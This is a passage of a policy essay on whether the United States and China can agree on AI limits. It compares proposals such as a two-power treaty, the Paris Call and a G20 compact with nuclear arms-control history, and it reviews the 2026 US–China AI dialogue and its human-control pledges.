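Washington and Beijing would probably find it easiest to agree about criminals and terrorists. *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026) reports that Xi told Trump in September that the two sides could jointly prevent the "misuse and abuse" of AI. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect the same common interest, and compare keeping chips from terrorists with guarding bomb material. But criminals can also use models that respectable companies publish. Bessent said that American companies needed to keep their lead as a defense against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Beijing is using open-source AI to win over other countries. It would lose some of that influence if it stopped its companies from publishing models. The Soviets had a similar grievance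 in 1963, when Washington asked for their help against China while planning to share nuclear missiles with West Germany.

Either the United States or China could sabotage a third country's AI project without the other's agreement. But the attacker would have to guess whether the other approved, and mistakenly attacking a project under the other's protection could start the war that the threat of sabotage was meant to prevent.

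### Would the excluded accept the rule?

The draft is fairer than the NPT in one way, because its training limits apply to the United States and China too. A country that joined would keep its access to chips for permitted uses. Scher and colleagues expect most governments to sign once they understand the danger, partly because the two leading countries have so much influence.

But two countries would decide what all the others may train, and their inspectors would have to approve every medium-sized run. The council could invite other countries to speak but not to vote. China and India called much milder nuclear rules a monopoly, and India could say the same of these.

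Whether outsiders would accept their treatment also depends on whether they share the two leaders' fear. A government that shares it would accept a good deal of unfairness to avoid extinction, but one that doesn't would see two rich countries with the best AI keeping others out of the market. It would risk less by trying to catch up anyway than China did in 1964, because it could start from a published model. Under Hendrycks's plan, nobody would ask outsiders for their consent, but the threat would give them a reason to hide their data centers.

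Companies raise a different problem. The US and Soviet governments built their own bombs, but private companies build most advanced AI, and they can move money, staff and software across borders. A US or Chinese law can bind companies based in that country, but it can do little about engineers who leave to start a company elsewhere.

### Who makes the nuclear comparison?

Shortly before his death in 2023, Henry Kissinger wrote *The Path to AI Arms Control* with the political scientist Graham Allison. They urged Washington and Beijing to begin talks while they were the only two AI superpowers. They drew on the history of nuclear arms control but stressed the differences, including the role of private companies and the speed of change.

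Scher and colleagues use the comparison, along with the Washington Naval Treaty and the ban on chemical weapons, as evidence that governments have accepted inspections and numerical limits before. They say the precedents show that such measures are possible, but not that they would work for AI. Katzke and Futerman argue that a race would make sense only if superintelligence, like the bomb, changed the military balance suddenly. They cite Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe, scholars of technology and power, who compare AI with electricity. Electricity changed armies slowly as it spread through whole economies, and nobody could have stopped its spread by guarding one material.

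In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the policy usually drawn from the nuclear comparison. They argue that governments cannot stop powerful models from spreading, and that relying on a ban would leave everyone unprepared when it failed. They would rather make society more resilient, for example by improving defenses against cyberattacks. Scher and colleagues answer that some attacks, possibly including those with biological weapons, may be much cheaper than any defense against them.

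Narayanan and Kapoor are right about models like today's, which have already spread. Their argument matters less if a single system could do irreversible harm, because then even a few years' delay would be worthwhile. The two sides disagree mostly about how dangerous future AI will be, and the history of nuclear weapons cannot settle that.

### Start with two or start with many?

The best reason to start with an agreement between the United States and China is speed. If the computing needed to build a dangerous model falls by two-thirds a year, waiting for every government to agree would use up the time in which chip controls work best. The two countries could also change the most by themselves, since most of the leading developers are in their territory, and they could offer others an agreement to join, as the superpowers did with the NPT.

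An agreement with many members would leave fewer outsiders to resent or undermine it. Attempts so far have been broad in membership or ambition but weak in content. On 9 November 2026, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. It promises outside testing "where appropriate" and shared warnings about serious incidents. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), the call has no deadlines or common limits on risk, and the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

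The Paris Call includes companies directly, which the nuclear treaties never had to do. This is useful because a company often learns of an incident before its government does, but Google and Meta can ignore the Call as easily as China can.

Britain hopes to include the major powers through the G20, a group of large economies that it will lead in 2027. The UK Prime Minister's Office (2026) announced in *We need to draw a line in the sand* that Andy Burnham would seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The G20 includes India, Japan, France and Russia as well as the United States and China, so a compact could reach most of the governments that might otherwise become third parties to a US–China agreement. They would also be more likely to accept rules they had helped to write. But the G20 works by consensus, and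 Trump opposes global rules.

The two approaches could support each other. Washington and Beijing could agree on limits first and let other governments take part in inspections and later decisions. That would require the two countries to share power while they still had the lead, which the nuclear powers have been slow to do.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to hold a new round of talks on AI safety. According to Chow's *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (2026), former American officials argued that the talks would serve American security because Washington could learn about China's progress, risks and vulnerabilities. The first session took place in September. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported that during Xi's visit to Washington that month, the two governments agreed to continue the talks in November and to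 set up a communication channel for AI incidents.

The White House named the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, so the title does not imply that the talks are about the system that Scher and colleagues want to ban. The Chinese government calls them the "AI Dialogue" in a statement quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

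The September summit produced no formal AI agreement. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy argue in *Before the first AI crisis* (2026) that the two governments need a habit of talking before something goes wrong. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline only after the Cuban crisis, so the AI channel would at least come before a crisis. But EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted in mid-November that it was unclear from public statements who would staff the channel or what would happen after a warning. An incident might also begin with a model from a third country, whose government would not be part of the channel.

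In a speech on 10 November describing the American aims, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in charge of them. He also wanted to prevent "a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Sharing test methods could help if the two governments later negotiated limits, because they would need a common way to assess what a model can do.

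In Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi called for closer coordination against AI's security risks and said that AI must always remain under human control (Xiong, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, 2026). Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). The next day, Bessent said the two had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved.

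That promise resembles China's pledge of no first use, because outsiders cannot easily check it. An officer who approves whatever a computer recommends is still technically involved. The promise also places no limit on how powerful a model either country may build, and Bessent said that it would not affect their competition. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) quotes analysts who think the new American chip rules could strain relations. Trump and Xi have not settled their tariff dispute, and they expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.
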